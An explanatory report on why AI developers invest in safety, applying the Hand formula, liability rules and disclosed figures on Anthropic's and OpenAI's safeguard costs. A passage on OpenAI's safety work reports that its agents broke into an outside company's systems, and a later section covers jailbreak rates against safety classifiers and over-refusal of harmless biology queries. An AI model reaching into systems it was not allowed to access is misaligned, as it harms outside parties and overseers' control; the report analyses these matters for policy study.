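# What makes it pay for AI firms to invest in safety: the cost-benefit test, its limits and the proposed remedies

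## How a firm decides how much to spend on safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) devote some of their money, computing power and staff time to keeping their systems from doing harm. How much they devote is a business decision as well as a moral one, and economists have studied similar decisions in other industries for decades. The standard account comes from law and economics, a field that studies how legal rules change what people and firms find worth doing. In that account, a profit-seeking firm keeps spending on safety until the next dollar would save or earn it no more than a dollar. Whether that is enough safety for everyone else depends on who would bear the harm.

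The stakes are largest for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from answering medical questions to writing and running software, so its developer cannot list in advance every way it might go wrong. The term "frontier" has no precise boundary, and the companies it covers change as the technology advances. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch describe a "frontier" lab simply as one that makes cutting-edge models.

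### The last dollar

A precaution is anything a developer does, at a cost, to make harm less likely or less severe. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size in money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces a 10% chance this year of an accident that would cost it $50 million. Its expected harm is $5 million. If more testing would cut the chance to 6%, expected harm would fall to $3 million, so the testing is worth buying if it costs less than $2 million. Courts make a similar comparison, called the Hand formula, when they judge whether someone was careless.

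Developers usually decide how much more to spend on safety, rather than whether to spend anything at all. Each additional purchase tends to reduce risk by less than the one before, because testing catches the obvious faults in the first weeks and rarer ones later. A profit-seeking firm therefore stops when one more dollar of precaution would return just a dollar, knowing that some accidents are still possible. This is not necessarily a failing, since society would also accept some risk when eliminating it could cost more than the harm it would prevent.

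Investing in safety usually saves a firm money in two main ways. The firm pays less in damages, because fewer victims win compensation in court or in a settlement, and it protects its reputation, so customers do not leave after an accident. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that catastrophic risks from AI models could expose it to product liabilities and reputational harm, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. A safer developer may also sell more to businesses, which want models they can easily control, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in remarks carried by Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). It may also hire and keep staff more easily, insure and borrow on better terms, avoid interruptions to its own work, and head off burdensome regulation.

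### Private return, social return and external cost

Together, these savings and earnings make up a precaution's private return, which is what it saves or earns the developer. Its social return is what it saves or earns everyone, including the developer. The two usually differ because of external costs, which are harms to people who had no part in the developer's decisions and receive no compensation.

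Suppose the accident in the example would cost the developer $50 million and impose an external cost of $150 million on outsiders, who never recover it. The developer can buy testing in steps of $1 million.

| Total spent on testing | Chance of the accident | Private return of the latest $1 million | Social return of the latest $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | | |
| $1 million | 6% | $2.0 million | $8.0 million |
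| $2 million | 4% | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $3 million | 3.2% | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| $4 million | 2.8% | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

The developer stops at $2 million because the second million only just pays for itself. Spending a third million would benefit society, since it would prevent $1.6 million of expected harm, but the developer would recover only $0.4 million of that. A fourth million would cost more than the expected harm it prevents.

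Let *x* be spending on safety, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *L* the loss that falls on the developer, and *H* the harm to everyone, including *L*. The developer minimizes *x + p(x)L*, so it spends until *−p′(x)L = 1*, where one more dollar lowers its own expected loss by one dollar. The best level of spending for society is where *−p′(x)H = 1*. Because each dollar lowers the chance of an accident by less than the last one did, this level is higher than the developer's whenever *H* is larger than *L*. Other private returns, such as extra sales, add to the left-hand side of the developer's equation and also raise its spending.

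A firm therefore spends "too little" on safety when a worthwhile precaution costs more than it returns to the firm but less than it returns to society. If the private return already covers the price, the firm buys the precaution even when the social return is much larger. The first million in the table, for example, has a social return four times its private return, and the developer still spends it. So showing that AI companies bear only part of the harm they might cause does not by itself establish that they neglect any particular precaution. To establish that, one has to look at the next precaution they have not yet bought.

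The account also assumes that the firm cares only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the same assumption in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, though they say they do not find it plausible. In their view, companies consist of people who care about what their products do, and because those motives will rarely work against safety, the profit-only firm is a kind of worst case. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven can make them so. Anthropic's founders have gone some way towards building other motives into the company's structure. They keep control of key decisions after the listing, and the company acknowledged to investors that this could lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests, as The Indian Express reported in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The profit-only assumption is still the right one for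 working out what profit alone will lead a firm to do.

### What the money buys

Most of what frontier developers call safety work falls into five kinds of precaution. Testing means probing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, ideally before release. Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse certain requests and using filters to block harmful exchanges. Security means protecting a model from theft or tampering, and keeping it out of systems it has no permission to access. Alignment research is the search for ways to make a model behave as its developer intends. Finally, a developer can delay training or release until work on the other four has produced better answers.

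Askell and colleagues count both direct spending on safety, which goes to data collection, testing and research, and indirect costs. The indirect costs include worse performance from safer products (such as self-driving cars with a speed limit), lost revenue from products a company decides not to build, and losing the advantage of being first to market. They caution that this advantage may not exist in AI, since latecomers in many industries do well by learning from the pioneer's mistakes.

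Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a continuous, overlapping run of releases to stay competitive. But *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) says the public version also disclosed that the company had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its then unreleased Astra models and was slowing development overall, according to Tech Brew. Neither company's accounts have a line for what its decision cost.

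### What developers disclose

Figures on the rest are scarce, and the best comes from one week at one company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company divides its computing power, or compute, its largest expense. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it had counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

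Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. The Business Times reports it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI systems carry out themselves, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* likewise gives a range of 6 to 12%, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work, whatever its purpose. More reports support the first reading, but only the 6% figure is reliable enough to use.

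Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of the sum involved. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is about $360 million, or roughly 2% of the company's $16.3 billion revenue over the same months. This estimate is crude because it applies a figure from one week in July to the preceding half-year, includes internal use that is not research, and leaves out salaries and the cost of delay. It suggests that compute for safety costs hundreds of millions of dollars per half-year, but I would not use it for anything more precise.

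The base is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter.

Anthropic gave investors no figure for safety research in its draft prospectus. It said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. A company that cannot estimate the return on its last safety dollar cannot apply the stopping rule precisely and has to rely on judgement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the public version of the prospectus plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety. If he is right, even a disclosure made under securities law may not accurately show what a developer does.

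OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is the overhead of one precaution, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6% share of research compute. OpenAI also reported, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that the documented workweeks of its Safety and Alignment researchers rose by 77% from January to September 2026. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI company. A profit-seeking firm would react this way if the accident had raised its estimate of the chance or cost of another, but so would a firm whose staff were simply alarmed. Without the starting level, the 77% rise can't be converted into a share of research effort or a sum in dollars.

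Outsiders have tried to fill this gap with substitute measures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But a blog post and a paper take very different amounts of work, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams began to publish more. A note at the top of the cross-posted version describes the link between the counts and what they are meant to measure as dubious.

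Grades of safety practice also don't show how much a company spends on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, which is evidence of large differences between companies' practices. Developers are not becoming more open about their work, either. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, with developers withholding even the size and training time of some models.

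### Four kinds of accident

Better accounts would still not show whether a developer spends enough, because that depends on how much harm its next precaution would prevent and who would bear that harm. Answering the question depends mainly on two distinctions. In both, "accident" includes misuse by a stranger as well as malfunction, since a developer might have prevented either.

The first distinction is between customer accidents, whose victims bought or used the product, and third-party accidents, whose victims had no dealings with the developer. Weil (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Liability* that users harmed by a system can demand compensation, move to a competitor or stop using such systems altogether, so a developer that wants their business has a reason to protect them. Third parties have no business to withdraw. Customers' leverage is also limited. Askell and colleagues point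 out that buyers can no more judge the safety of a complex model than passengers can inspect aviation software, and a buyer who cannot see a risk will not pay to avoid it.

The second distinction is scale. Small harms recur, so a developer learns from experience how often they happen and what they cost. A catastrophe is a single event that causes mass death or at least a billion dollars of damage. The developer may have no precedent from which to estimate its probability, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

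Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of accident:

- **Small customer accident.** A coding assistant deletes a week of a subscriber's work.
- **Small third-party accident.** In an example of Weil's, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent, unknown to the user, sends phishing emails and steals strangers' identities.
- **Customer catastrophe.** A faulty update to an agent corrupts the records of hundreds of banks that rely on it, all on the same day, at a cost of several billion dollars.
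- **Third-party catastrophe.** A model helps a novice make a biological weapon. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help of this sort.

The same fault can endanger both a firm's customers and outsiders. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered the buyers and any pedestrians in front of them. Because good brakes protect both groups, drivers' willingness to pay for them also makes pedestrians somewhat safer. How far AI customers' demands protect outsiders will depend on how often the same precaution protects both.

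A developer guided by profit alone will spend as much on safety as society would want if its own return still covers the cost of the last precaution that is worth its cost to society. Askell and colleagues cite the theoretical result that companies spend the socially optimal amount on product safety when markets function well and both companies and consumers know a product's expected harm perfectly. Frontier AI meets those conditions far better for some accidents than for others. In September 2026, Ghaffary reported, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a stronger claim, that AI companies would pace the technology safely on their own.

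## The cost-benefit test in law and economics

Economists have a more precise version of the claim that companies will take enough care on their own, which is that companies will do so if the law makes them pay for the harm they cause. The rule behind this claim comes from a dispute about a sunken barge.

### The barge case

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, and five other barges were tied outside it, extending into the river. Two men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and all six barges broke loose and drifted until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Two tugs that came to help had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The bargee, who was employed to look after it, had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

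In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the barge's owner wanted the tug's operators to pay for the loss. They answered that the owner should bear part of it because its employee should have been on board. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found no general rule about when a bargee may leave his barge. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if *B* is less than *P* multiplied by *L*.

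Hand put no numbers into his formula. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges in the short days of a wartime January, so careless work on the lines was to be expected, and that keeping a man aboard was not much to ask. He held only that the owner needed a bargee there during daylight working hours, unless the man had an excuse for being away. The owner recovered all of its damages from the collision but only two thirds of those from the sinking. The formula thus reduced the compensation of a victim who could have limited its own loss. Courts have since used the same reasoning mainly to judge the people who cause accidents.

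### What the next precaution prevents

Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* takes *P* in Hand's formula to be the amount by which a precaution reduces the chance of an accident. A literal reading, in which *P* is the whole chance, can mislead because few precautions remove all of it. If the chance is *P₀* without the precaution and *P₁* with it, the developer has a duty to take the precaution when *B < (P₀ − P₁)L*. If the precaution also makes the accident less severe, reducing the loss from *L₀* to *L₁*, it is worth taking when *B < P₀L₀ − P₁L₁*.

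*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a handout for law students (Pandya, 2025), gives the example of a railroad whose sparks have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 a year and lower the chance of fire to 30%, preventing $40,000 of expected harm, so a railroad without them is negligent. Electrifying the line would end the fires, but it would cost $200,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm, so the railroad need not do it. If the arresters instead cost $60,000 a year, they would cost more than the $40,000 of harm they prevent, and the railroad would not need them either. Comparing their cost with the whole $100,000 would wrongly suggest that it did.

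The comparison also has to account for the precautions the railroad has already taken. Once it has fitted the arresters, electrification can prevent only the remaining $60,000 of harm. For precautions that come in small units, such as hours of testing, repeating the comparison for each additional unit leads to the social optimum described earlier.

Pandya adds two complications that matter for AI developers. First, *B* includes forgone profit. If electrification cost $35,000 and the railroad lost another $210,000 by driving away enthusiasts who ride the line for its coal-powered engines, the true cost would be $245,000. Revenue that a developer gives up by delaying a release counts in the same way. Second, precautions can prevent more harm together than the sum of what each prevents alone. In a variant of the example, arresters cost $50,000 and prevent $40,000 of harm, while a water tank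 costs $15,000 and prevents $12,500. Each costs more than the harm it prevents, but together they cost $65,000 and prevent $89,500, so a railroad that tested its options one at a time would wrongly reject both.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Pandya notes that judges do not usually instruct juries in the formula, and that Hand himself thought its terms hard to estimate precisely. Weil argues that the formula is still relevant because the ordinary standard of "reasonable care" already involves weighing risks against burdens. He thinks judges and juries approximate the formula, with a good deal of random error.

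### A safer version of the same product

When a product's design injures someone, courts in many American states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the harm. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this test in its 1998 restatement of product-liability law. The claimant identifies a change the manufacturer could have made, and the court weighs its cost and any loss of usefulness against the harm it would have prevented. This is the marginal Hand formula again, and the two probabilities are those of harm from the product as sold and from the proposed alternative.

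The result of a cost-benefit test can depend on the value placed on a death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) recounts a suit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The claimants argued that General Motors (GM) could have removed the risk of a fuel fire by moving the tank nine inches farther from the bumper, for $8.59 a car. A GM engineer had calculated in 1973 that preventing all such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, so the safer design cost about four times what it was worth. But the engineer had valued each death at $200,000. At roughly $780,000, the benefit would have matched the cost, and any higher value would have favored the safer design.

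What counts as a reasonable design also changes over time. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that firms should keep improving their products as technology advances, so that the last increment of safety still costs about what it is worth. A developer may therefore have a duty to include a safeguard in this year's AI model that was too expensive for last year's.

However, the test only compares a product with a safer version of the same product. A court applying it does not normally ask how many units the firm should have sold, or whether it should have gone into that business.

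### A trillion-dollar example

The figures in the following example are invented. A developer runs an AI model that could do $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. Each year the developer can run the model with no safeguards, basic safeguards, or full safeguards, which include the basic ones.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost of safeguards | Yearly chance of the harm | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
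| None | $0 | 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Basic | $0.5 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Full | $2 billion | 0.2% | $2 billion | $4 billion |

Full safeguards are best for society because they give the lowest total of safeguard costs and expected harm. The marginal test gives the same answer. Basic safeguards cost $0.5 billion and prevent $5 billion of expected harm, and moving from basic to full safeguards costs another $1.5 billion and prevents another $3 billion of harm. A developer that stopped at basic safeguards would be negligent under Hand's rule, even though it had already halved the risk. The $1 trillion is meant to include a price for any deaths, though it may not be possible to set such a price for mass death.

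### Care under two liability rules

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable precautions, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Both rules lead to the same safeguards in the basic economic model, which assumes that the developer can pay the damages, courts make no mistakes, and victims can do nothing to protect themselves.

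Under strict liability, the developer pays for both its safeguards and the harm, so its expected yearly cost is the same as society's: $10 billion with no safeguards, $5.5 billion with basic ones and $4 billion with full ones. It therefore chooses full safeguards. Under negligence, the first two costs are unchanged because a court would find the developer careless in either case. With full safeguards, the developer owes no damages and pays only the $2 billion they cost, so it chooses them again by a wider margin.

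In general, let *x\** be the spending on care that minimizes *x + p(x)H*, where *H* is the harm to everyone. Under strict liability the developer pays that whole sum, so it spends *x\**. Under negligence, with the legal standard set at *x\**, a developer that spends less than the standard pays *x + p(x)H*, which is at least *x\* + p(x\*)H*. A developer that meets the standard pays only *x\**, which is less, and spending more than that saves it nothing.

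Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the $2 billion of expected harm that remains even with full safeguards. Suppose the model earns $3 billion a year before safety costs and damages, and that this equals its total value to society. Under negligence, the developer clears $1 billion after paying $2 billion for safeguards, so it keeps the model running. Society loses $1 billion a year, because the model's total costs, including the remaining harm, are $4 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss itself, so it shuts the model down. Economists use the term "problem of activity levels" for the tendency of a careful firm to do too much of a risky activity when it does not pay for the remaining harm.

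In principle a court could treat doing less of an activity as one more precaution and apply Hand's formula to it. Weil explains that courts don't because they would have to decide what a particular car trip was worth to the driver, or a dog to its owner, and they have no good way to find out. Strict liability leaves the decision to the person who knows that value.

The negligence rule can also keep an activity too small. Weil takes an example from the legal scholars Gilo and Guttel, in which a factory earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm to its neighbours at low output, and earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm at high output. A taller smokestack would prevent all the harm for $120. At low output the smokestack costs more than the harm, so the factory need not build it and keeps the full $1,000. At high output it must build the smokestack, which leaves $980. The factory therefore stays at low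 output and keeps harming its neighbours, although society would be $90 better off with high output and the smokestack. An AI developer might likewise keep a product just below the scale at which a court would expect a costly safeguard.

### The argument that liability suffices

The case for relying on liability alone is strongest if the rule is strict liability. It then needs four premises:

1. The developer can pay any judgment.
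2. The law charges the developer for all the harm it causes.
3. The developer keeps the benefit of its precautions, and delay costs it what delay costs society.
4. The developer can estimate the chance and size of the harm.

Each premise is needed to get a term in Hand's comparison right. The developer's loss, *L*, equals society's if the developer is charged for all the harm it causes and can pay. Its burden, *B*, is right only if safety work does not mostly benefit competitors and the developer loses exactly as much from waiting a month as society does. Without tolerable estimates of the probability of harm, *P*, and of *L*, the developer has nothing to compare with the cost of a safeguard.

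If all four hold, the developer in the example bears the costs in the last column of the table, so it buys full safeguards without a regulator telling it to. It would also give up a model worth less than $4 billion a year. This is true even if the developer doesn't care about strangers and its customers don't understand the risk. The government doesn't have to know what safeguards cost or how well they work, which the developer probably knows better. A court only has to establish afterwards who caused the harm and how large it was.

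The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to show that one of them is false for frontier AI by enough to change what a developer does. Two older objections are to the cost-benefit test itself.

### Juries that punish the sum

A firm can follow the test only if doing the calculation is safe, and car makers have found that it may not be. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stopped on a freeway and another car hit it from behind. The crash and fire killed the driver and seriously injured Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. A jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, though a judge later cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) had made the car notorious by reporting that Ford waited eight years to make inexpensive improvements because its internal cost-benefit analysis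 had shown that acting sooner would not be profitable.

According to Viscusi, Ford prepared the analysis in anticipation of a federal safety rule, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear impacts like the one in Grimshaw's case. Ford put the cost of the design change at $137.5 million and its benefits at $49.6 million. At the usually quoted $11 a vehicle, that cost covers 12.5 million vehicles, far more than the just over two million Pintos that Mother Jones counted on the road.

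Ford's analysis was still bad, because it valued each burn death at $200,000, roughly what courts awarded the families of people killed in accidents. Such awards mainly replace lost income and leave out what the victims would have paid to stay alive. Economists prefer the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $910 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the group would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. That was the US Department of Transportation's figure when Viscusi wrote, and even after adjusting for inflation it is several times Ford's. Tripling Ford's estimate of the benefits would have been more than enough to justify the design change.

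Juries may punish companies for good analyses as well as bad ones. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a case about a car accident, varying whether and how the company had weighed risk against cost. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done such an analysis. Following the methods that government regulators use did not protect it. When the company placed a higher value on safety, participants used that value as a starting point and set higher damages. In later experiments reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi found that awards also varied with how the analysis was presented at trial.

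Hindsight explains part of this. Jurors see a dead passenger and an $11 part, while the company had to compare the cost of millions of parts with a small probability of death in each car. Viscusi quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's observation that the injured claimant appears "as a person, not a probability". In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that mock jurors misapplied negligence rules most badly when the probability was low and the loss large, and that state judges made fewer errors. An AI developer that recorded a 0.2% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar harm, bought every safeguard that the cost-benefit test justified and went ahead could therefore find itself in Ford's position.

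Not everyone accepts this account of juries. The participants answered a survey rather than sitting through a trial. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, called the result unsurprising after the outcry over Ford's decision. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argued that a related study by Hastie and Viscusi did not justify changing how courts set punitive damages.

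Punitive damages make accidents more expensive for firms, which should push them towards more care. Viscusi's findings about juries, even if correct, do not show that liability makes firms careless. The more serious danger is that firms stop writing risks down. GM learned that the ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position, cutting the power and possibly disabling the airbags. In 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not begin one until 2014. Viscusi calculates that preventing the 13 deaths GM acknowledged would have been worth $118 million. Counting the 50 deaths that the administrator of GM's compensation fund had certified by January 2015 raises that to $455 million. Meanwhile, GM had told staff in a memo to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety". Viscusi thinks it reasonable to suppose that fear of lawsuits helped to produce this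 culture, though he concedes that nobody has established the link.

So the objection mainly challenges the premise that the developer can estimate the harm, because a firm that is afraid of its own estimates will make fewer of them. Viscusi proposes that companies put a higher value on lives and that the law protect them when they analyze product risks. Strict liability would also help. The developer would have to compensate victims however careful it was, so they would not need to prove that it made a bad trade-off, although a claim for punitive damages could still bring its memos into court.

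### Reasonable risks to strangers

Weil accepts efficiency as the goal and argues that Hand's formula fails to achieve it. Even when courts apply it perfectly, a firm can impose "reasonable" risks on strangers without paying them. In the trillion-dollar example, those risks come to $2 billion a year, and a developer with full safeguards would owe nothing if the harm occurred.

Weil argues that people not only do too much of a risky activity but also choose too risky a form of it. Heavy cars are more likely than light ones to kill the pedestrians they hit, but the law requires much the same care from both drivers. Requiring more care for the more dangerous option would not necessarily solve the problem. In one of his numerical examples, where each additional precaution achieves less than the one before, the formula requires $100 of care against a possible injury of $341 and leaves the victim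 with $241 of expected harm. Against an injury of $6,795, it requires $1,000 of care and leaves $2,049. Someone who picks the more dangerous option therefore pays less than a third of the extra cost it creates. The result depends on how quickly risk falls with spending. The problem disappears for one particular curve, but there is no reason to expect AI risks to follow it.

Mistakes by courts also distort firms' incentives under negligence. Weil describes a $900 precaution that would cut the chance of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point. It would prevent $1,000 of expected harm, so the firm should take it. But the firm will do so only if it expects a more than 90% chance of being held liable for skipping it. When courts' errors are small, firms may instead take excessive care to avoid being found negligent. Strict liability avoids both distortions because the court does not have to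 judge the firm's care.

The standard reply, from Landes and Posner, is that strict liability weakens victims' reasons to protect themselves. A farmer who is certain of compensation may plant crops beside a railroad. Because of this objection, Weil does not propose strict liability in every case. Where neither side was careless, he would have the jury divide the loss according to who could have prevented it more cheaply. He would also keep the negligence rule for customers, who can bargain with the firm over any risk they understand.

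The reply is much weaker for catastrophes that harm third parties. People who have never used a model can do little to avoid a pandemic that it helped someone to start, so compensating them would hardly make them careless. Weil's reasoning supports something close to strict liability for accidents of that kind, and he has since based proposals for AI on it. His critique therefore narrows the argument from liability but doesn't refute it. Under a negligence rule, the premise that the law charges a developer for all the harm it causes is already false if the developer takes reasonable care.

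## Applying the test to a frontier AI model

A court that applied Hand's formula to an AI model would need to estimate the burden of taking precautions, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. Developers have begun to publish figures for the burden of some safeguards, but estimating the probability and the loss takes more guesswork.

### What a safeguard costs

Developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to spot dangerous requests and answers, to screen what passes between users and their models. Anthropic built a set to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it raised compute costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra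 0.38% of harmless requests. The next version adds about 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. In a month-long trial on a newer model, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains where the saving came from. Reading each answer together with its prompt caught more attacks than checking the two separately, but it cost about 50% more to run. The team therefore added a cheap first screen that passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final version, that screen is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. A precaution that had added almost a quarter to the cost of running a model became nearly free within about a year, so a developer who could have justified going without it in 2025 would find that much harder now.

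Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what these percentages mean in dollars. The Tom's Hardware estimate used earlier puts the compute for serving customers at $3.02 billion at most in the first half of 2026, or about $6 billion a year. At one per cent of that, the newer classifiers would cost about $60 million a year, while the older ones would have cost about $1.4 billion. Both estimates assume that the classifiers cover all customer traffic and that the overhead is similar on newer models.

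Other safeguards are still expensive. *Exstill* (2026) notes that OpenAI monitors everything its Astra model does with outside tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, and that the company acknowledges this takes significant compute. Constantin gives a figure of 20% for the overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring, about twenty times that of Anthropic's classifiers.

Besides using compute, safeguards can make a model less useful. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries because its assessments indicated that the model could give someone trying to make a weapon help that was unavailable elsewhere. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the blocked queries, which included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, went to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted this loss to avoid holding back the whole model for weeks or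 months while the classifier improved. A retrained classifier later cut the diversions by about 85%, though Fable 5 still does not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic made a similar trade-off in computer security, where a stronger classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, according to *Redeploying Fable 5*.

In Hand's test, the burden of a precaution should include what a biologist loses when the model refuses a request. A developer guided by profit counts that loss only to the extent that the biologist pays less or goes elsewhere, so it could refuse too many requests as well as too few.

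### Estimating the probability

The probability that a model helps bring about a biological weapons attack is the product of several chances: that someone tries, that they get past the safeguards, that the model's help makes the difference, and that the attack then works. The tests that developers run on their models, called evaluations, mostly measure how hard the safeguards are to get past and how much help the model could give.

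Testers attacking Anthropic's newest classifiers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rate for the first version was 0.019. This suggests that the new version is harder to break, although the comparison is loose because the bounties and questions changed between rounds. Neither rate can serve as the *P* in Hand's formula, since nobody knows how many real attackers there are or how skilled they are. The results also depend on who does the testing. Cunningham and colleagues mention that no tester in the bounty programme fully broke an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

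Incident records are better suited to frequent harms. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes requiring companies that use AI to report major failures and near misses to a central database. Developers could no longer call a type of failure unforeseeable once it had appeared there often enough. Insurers gather similar data and use it to set premiums.

Such a database helps little in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Even if that chance were 50% a year, four years would still pass without one about 6% of the time, so a few years without a catastrophe rule out very little. Its records also come mostly from models weaker than those now on sale.

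Expert estimates can fill the gap, but nobody can check them against outcomes, and experts disagree widely about the worst risks. The estimates may be more useful in court as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. An expert's advance warning helps to show this, whatever number the expert put on the harm.

A developer can partly overcome this ignorance because it knows roughly what a safeguard costs. It can calculate how much the safeguard would have to reduce the probability of the loss to be worth buying, but it needs a value for the loss to do so.

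### Putting a price on the loss

Property damage is easier to value than deaths because it is the cost of repair or replacement plus the income lost in the meantime. For deaths, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, described earlier. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets this at $14.2 million, up from the $9.1 million that Viscusi cited, to keep up with prices and incomes. At the current figure, an attack that killed 10,000 people would cause a loss of $142 billion, not counting property damage.

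The table applies that value to the rough costs of Anthropic's two sets of classifiers, counting only compute.

| | First version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 23.7% | 1% |
| Approximate yearly cost | $1.4 billion | $60 million |
| Deaths it must prevent in an average year to be worthwhile | 101 | 4 |
| Or: cut in the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 | 1 percentage point | 0.04 percentage points |

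Suppose the yearly chance of such an attack is 0.1% without classifiers and that either version would halve it. Only the newer version is then worth its cost. If the chance is 3%, both are. So a developer that knows only that the true figure is between 0.1% and 3% should still adopt the newer one. Uncertainty about *P* matters less for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones, such as a long delay, where the decision depends on a value of *P* that nobody can supply.

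Government agencies do not agree on the value of a life. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes Viscusi's objection that the proposal had no sound rationale. The value used for children matters for AI because several of the best-known suits against chatbot makers concern teenagers. A developer's expected loss may also be well below the loss to society, because court awards for deaths can be far lower than the values agencies use, as they were in Ford's day.

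### Who chooses the alternative design

The alternative-design test is harder to apply to a language model than to a car's fuel tank. A developer often cannot say which part of a model's training led it to encourage a delusion, and retraining the model to remove one behaviour may change others. Htin concludes that the burden is largely undefined for such systems. Courts then tend to reason in hindsight that, because harm occurred, the developer must have omitted a precaution.

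Claimants can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a design change outside the model. They might propose a classifier, an age check, a rule that ends a conversation and offers a crisis line, or a stricter policy on suspending accounts. An expert can measure the cost and effect of each without explaining how the model works. Claimants could also compare the model with an earlier version or a competitor's.

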